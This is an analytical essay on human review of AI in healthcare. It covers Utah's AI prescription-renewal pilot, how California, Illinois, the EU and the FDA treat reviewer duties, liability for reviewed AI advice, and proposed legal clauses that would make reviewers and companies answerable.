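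The argument about access is strong, but the others are weaker. An emergency refill covers a short gap, usually at a pharmacy where the patient is known, while an AI renewal can last 90 days and be repeated. Even by the memo's account, past records matter most in long-term illness. Physician review in phase one does not protect patients in phase three. The drug list does include medicines that need blood tests, such as levothyroxine and metformin, and the memo even contains proposed test requirements for some of the listed drugs.

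Those proposals are probably the best part of the memo. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent procedures and drugs such as ibuprofen, and any worrying answer would go to a physician. These patients would start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about day 90 and have current lab results on file. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, patients would need a basic blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. Under rules like these, a missing result would be a reason to involve a person. The state could extend such rules to lisinopril and every other drug whose safe dose depends on a test.

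### The medical board against the state

Utah's medical board learned of the pilot after it had begun. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that the state hadn't consulted it.

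Speaking for himself, Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told Perrone in an interview that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their health or circumstances have changed. The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

State officials replied that companies must submit a detailed safety plan, which the state vets. Doctronic's cofounder Matt Pavelle told Axios (*Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026) that physicians would oversee every prescription in the first phase and stay involved afterward. The state had also cited data showing that the AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases. That number probably comes from a study in Doctronic's application, in which the AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent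 care visits. The study didn't test renewals. When physicians reviewed actual renewals, the first reviewer agreed with 91% of the approvals.

Federal oversight is also unsettled. Some experts think Doctronic's AI makes the kind of medical decision that the Food and Drug Administration should regulate, but the company's executives wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought the agency's permission.

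The board is right that a renewal should be a chance to reassess the patient, but in many cases a clinician clicks through a queue, or the patient runs out because nobody is available to renew the prescription. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Doctronic charges $4 and works at any hour. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in *JAMA Health Forum*, accepts that the pilot addresses real problems of cost and supply and calls the pilot's safeguards meaningful.

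Supporters sometimes overstate how much harm faster renewals could prevent. Both the state and Doctronic cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle himself attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, and that share includes people who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal wouldn't help. Three months in, the state had anecdotes about convenience and multilingual support but no robust evidence of benefit.

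The dispute has improved the pilot. The board and the state now have a joint working group, and the state has started an independent evaluation and revised the liability terms. Doctronic's first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and any extension needed the state's approval. On November 19, Nonalgorithmic described the service as still available.

Neither side has yet measured how often ordinary clinics renew prescriptions they shouldn't. The volunteer clinicians could review a few hundred clinic renewals mixed with the AI's, seeing the patients' lab results but not whether a clinic or the AI made each renewal. If the AI made serious mistakes no more often than the clinics, the state would have a much stronger case for loosening the check.

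## Making someone answerable for the check

Utah can set separate review rules for each pilot because it negotiates with one company at a time. Most AI health services operate under general laws, several of which now require a human check or reward a company for having one. To do the job properly, a reviewer needs the competence to judge the case, enough time, enough information, and the power to refuse approval. None of the main laws in California, Illinois and the European Union guarantees all four, nor does guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). None of these laws or guidance documents requires a service to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

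### Two California laws

A California clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must label the message as AI-generated and explain how to reach a person. *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws, lets the clinic omit both if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

The law doesn't define review, so it would probably count if a doctor skimmed a draft in ten seconds without opening the patient's chart. The same skim would probably count from anyone else licensed under the part of California law that governs the health professions, which also covers acupuncturists and veterinarians. The law is mainly about disclosure, and it wouldn't make sense to put an AI warning on a message that a doctor had largely rewritten. But there is little reason to drop the instructions for reaching a person, since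 a patient may want to question a message whether or not somebody has read it.

California's law on insurers is much stricter about who reviews a case and what they consider. AGORA's text of *California SB 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may make those decisions. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The insurer must also give the treating doctor the name and direct phone number of the person responsible for a denial.

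Cigna's doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, could hardly have considered any patient's history. But the California law sets no minimum time for a review, only a deadline, normally five business days, or 72 hours when a longer wait would endanger the patient. The state can fine an insurer for violating any part of the law, but a missed deadline is much easier to prove than a careless review.

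The law also focuses on refusals, because insurers do most of their harm by refusing care. An AI prescribing service can do more harm by approving a drug than by refusing one, so a similar law for prescribing would have to cover approvals.

### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois mostly limits what the software may do. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in 2025, allows therapists to use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes. They may not let it conduct therapy, detect clients' emotions or make therapeutic decisions by itself. These bans apply at any hour and don't depend on an attentive reviewer.

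The law allows AI to draft a treatment plan only with the therapist's "review and approval", but it doesn't define that phrase, so a therapist who approved 30 plans in quick succession might comply. She must also keep "full responsibility" for everything the system produces and for its use of data, although she can't see what a software company does with her clients' records. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so it's unclear whether it applies when someone discusses depression with a general chatbot.

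### The EU's capable overseer

The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing a capable reviewer. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *Article 26* requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and usually to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs include when a reviewer opened and closed each case, an investigator could see how long she spent on it.

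Neither article mentions time to review, though "support" could include it. The provision on automation bias is also weak because developers need only enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it. The clinicians studied by Choudhury and colleagues gave wrong AI recommendations lower trust ratings but still accepted half of them. Organizations can also treat the requirement as paperwork. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams tend to point to an organizational chart and assume it proves they have assigned oversight.

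The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including emergency triage software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, so a chatbot sold for general conversation may be exempt from the requirements even if many people ask it about symptoms such as chest pain.

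### The FDA's independent review test

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates a product can depend on whether a human can review its advice. Federal law does not count some software that advises clinicians as a medical device. One condition for this exclusion is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

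The FDA explained this condition in guidance issued in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how it performed in studies. The software should also show reviewers what patient information is missing, such as a kidney test that isn't on file.

Under the guidance, software for urgent decisions fails the condition, because a clinician probably won't have time to check the advice and is more likely to defer to it. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a clinician to consider, but it would still oversee one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

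But the guidance isn't binding, and the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is "time-critical", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The legal condition also concerns what the developer intends, so a product can probably keep its exemption even if busy doctors approve its advice without reading it. The FDA considers software that advises patients directly to be a device, but the guidance mostly refers developers of these products to other policies.

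| Rule | Competence | Time | Information | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, patient messages | Any health license | No | No | Not mentioned |
| California, insurers | Yes, for the specific clinical issue | Deadlines only | Yes | Yes, a professional makes the decision |
| Illinois, therapy | A therapist's license | No | No | Yes, by withholding approval |
| EU, high-risk systems | Yes, with training | Only if "support" includes it | About the system, less about the patient | Yes |
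| FDA, software for clinicians | The developer names the intended user | Excludes urgent decisions | Yes | Assumed |

### Who pays when reviewed advice does harm

Suppose an AI advises a vomiting man with diabetes to rest at home, a nurse at a telehealth company approves the advice, and the man dies. His family could make a claim against three parties.

The nurse is liable if a careful nurse with the same information would have stopped the advice. The family has a strong case if she saw the conversation and it mentioned the patient's skipped insulin, but a weak one if she saw only a summary that left it out.

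The expert's employer usually shares liability for her mistakes. It may also be liable for using an untested AI tool, according to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*.

The developer may be liable if its software is defective, but will probably argue that the nurse was there to catch mistakes, much as drug makers argue that they only have to warn the doctor. Courts also haven't settled when software counts as a product under product liability law.

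All three may have a good defense. The nurse did what she could with the summary, the employer followed normal practice, and the developer warned that a clinician must check everything. The family could then lose against all of them even though better questions would have saved the patient.

### Five parties to one renewal

Automated renewals can make it even harder to find someone to hold responsible. Take the man on lisinopril whose kidneys have weakened, and suppose Doctronic's AI renews his prescription at a time when physicians review only a sample. He collapses and goes to the hospital. Jaiswal and colleagues, whose paper Nonalgorithmic summarizes, trace responsibility for such a renewal through five parties:

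- The *contracted physician* reviewed earlier requests from other patients and never saw his.
- The *state agency* let the service operate, but governments are usually hard to sue over such decisions.
- The *pharmacy* saw a familiar drug at a familiar dose, with no kidney test to raise a concern, and courts have tied pharmacists' duty to warn largely to what they know.
- The *patient* accepted the terms of service. If he declined to share his medical records, Doctronic has a note of his reasons, which its lawyers could use against him.
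- The *developer*, Doctronic, built and runs the system that made the decision, so it is the obvious party to answer for it.

Doctronic's terms of service make that difficult. According to Jaiswal and colleagues, Doctronic uses them to deny that its service creates a physician–patient relationship, which a malpractice claim normally requires. It also caps damages and requires individual arbitration, so he couldn't take his case to a jury or join with other patients. Doctors normally must keep medical records and give patients copies, but Doctronic's agreement with the state exempts it from both duties, so he may struggle to prove what information the AI had.

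He would still have some chance of compensation. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and courts in many states refuse to enforce contracts that excuse medical negligence. Utah has revised the pilot's liability terms, but the terms of service are a separate contract between the company and the patient.

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether an AI company would have the same responsibility. She adds that courts haven't settled the question, mostly because nobody has asked them to. In *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin suggests that the malpractice cover for the AI's decisions may influence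 how courts eventually rule.

### From developer to doctor

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, May 2026) that review requirements shift responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Their example is an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a cyst she judges harmless. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she follows the tool, the patient may have needless and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrules it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

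Agreeing with the AI is therefore less work for her, and may feel legally safer, even when she thinks it is wrong. The example is hypothetical and doesn't show how a court would treat a doctor who had recorded good reasons for disagreeing. Doctors have long had to interpret tests that other people designed, but they usually order a test to answer a particular question, whereas an AI tool may comment on every patient.

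Under the FDA's exclusion, a developer that lets doctors check its software's advice may avoid agency review of the product. Each doctor must then judge, in a few minutes per patient, whether to trust software that a regulator could have examined once for everyone. Hiring reviewers may also help a company in court by giving it someone else to blame, even if they catch very few errors.

Price (2026), a law professor at the University of Michigan, agrees in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that leaving final responsibility with the physician fits modern medicine poorly. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants regulators to give clinicians clear and limited roles for now. In the long run, he wants regulators to test AI products with minimal help from clinicians and then audit random samples. Developers would then have to prove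 that their products are safe without an expert to catch the AI's mistakes. This wouldn't help the man on lisinopril unless the tests and audits included blood results that the AI couldn't see.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) compares some people who work with automated systems to the parts of a car that fold up in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who had little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

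One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots made serious mistakes and lost control of the plane, but automation had been doing most of their ordinary flying, they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over at a very difficult moment.

A nurse who gets 15 seconds per case and a summary that omits the patient's diabetes is in a similar position. Disciplining her doesn't change the caseload or the screen, so the next nurse will probably miss the next case. Yet *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of earlier research, found 13 papers that kept responsibility with the clinician, while two pointed out that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision.

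But some reviewers who get the blame did have control. Happel's pharmacy had her allergy on file and needed to make only one phone call. Cigna's doctors worked within a system that rewarded speed, but a physician can refuse to sign what he hasn't read, even if refusing might damage his career. Investigators should ask what the reviewer could realistically have seen and done.

### What a named reviewer offers

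There is still a strong case for making a named, licensed person answerable for the advice. Unlike software, that person can lose their license or face a malpractice claim, and so has personal reasons to be careful. Medical Protection (2025), an organization that defends doctors and dentists, bases its AI framework on clinicians supervising and signing off the output.

A named person also gives the patient someone to turn to. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, developers and clinicians mostly favored shared responsibility, while most patients were more concerned with who would help them if the AI's prediction was wrong. If several parties share responsibility, a patient could have to contact each of them to get help.

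A license doesn't guarantee careful review, since Cigna's doctors were licensed too. It might have made more difference if they had been reachable. Under California's rule, the treating doctor would have received a direct phone number with every denial. If 1% of the 121,000 denials that one Cigna doctor issued in two months had led to a call, that Cigna doctor would have received about 28 calls every working day.

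Personal liability can influence only the choices a reviewer controls, and reviewers rarely set their own caseloads. Suppose a careful review costs a company $4 more per case than a quick one and prevents one injury, worth $50,000, in every 5,000 cases. That is $10 of harm prevented per case, which is more than the added cost. But if only one injured patient in ten is compensated, careful reviews save the company just $1 per case in compensation. The company will make more money from quick reviews unless patients can claim more easily or a regulator steps in. Suing the reviewer won't change that if the company doesn't pay the damages.

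### Clauses for a reviewer's duty

A useful law would cover every service that must have a human check or that advertises one. It would place duties on the company as well as the reviewer.

| What the law would require | The failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The reviewer is competent in the kind of case she reviews. | A license in an unrelated field is enough. |
| The company times careful reviews, limits caseloads to match and logs the time spent on each case. | Doctors sign off cases in 1.2 seconds. |
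| The reviewer sees the patient's own words, relevant test results and a list of what is missing, and can contact the patient. | A neat summary hides the diabetes, or a renewal goes through without a kidney test. |
| Refusing takes no more work than approving, brings no penalty and leaves the patient with a safe alternative. | A pharmacist approves a doubtful renewal so that the patient won't run out of tablets. |
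| The company plants errors among real cases and reports the detection rate for each kind of mistake to the regulator. | A high agreement rate hides reviewers who miss most errors. |
| In a possible emergency, the software gives cautious advice at once and the review follows. | A patient who needs an ambulance waits for a nurse. |
| The patient can find out who reviewed the case, contact that person through the company and get a copy of what the reviewer saw. | An injured patient can't learn who made the decision or prove what went wrong. |
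| The reviewer answers for what a careful colleague would have caught in the same conditions. The company answers for those conditions, and the developer for defects in the software. | The reviewer becomes a moral crumple zone. |
| When nobody reviews a case, the company answers for the decision as a prescribing doctor would. | Responsibility disappears once physicians stop checking every case. |
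| The company carries insurance, and its terms of service can't cap or exclude compensation for injury. | Patients have legal rights that they can't use in practice. |

Reviewers may fear harassment if every patient has their name, which is why patients would contact them through the company.

Companies will object most to the last two clauses, arguing that liability would make cheap services impossible. The cost of liability depends on how safe the service is. If one renewal in 100,000 causes a $50,000 injury, full compensation comes to 50 cents per renewal, which a service that charges $4 could probably afford. If the rate is one in 5,000, compensation comes to $10 per renewal, and the service can charge $4 only because injured patients bear most of the cost.
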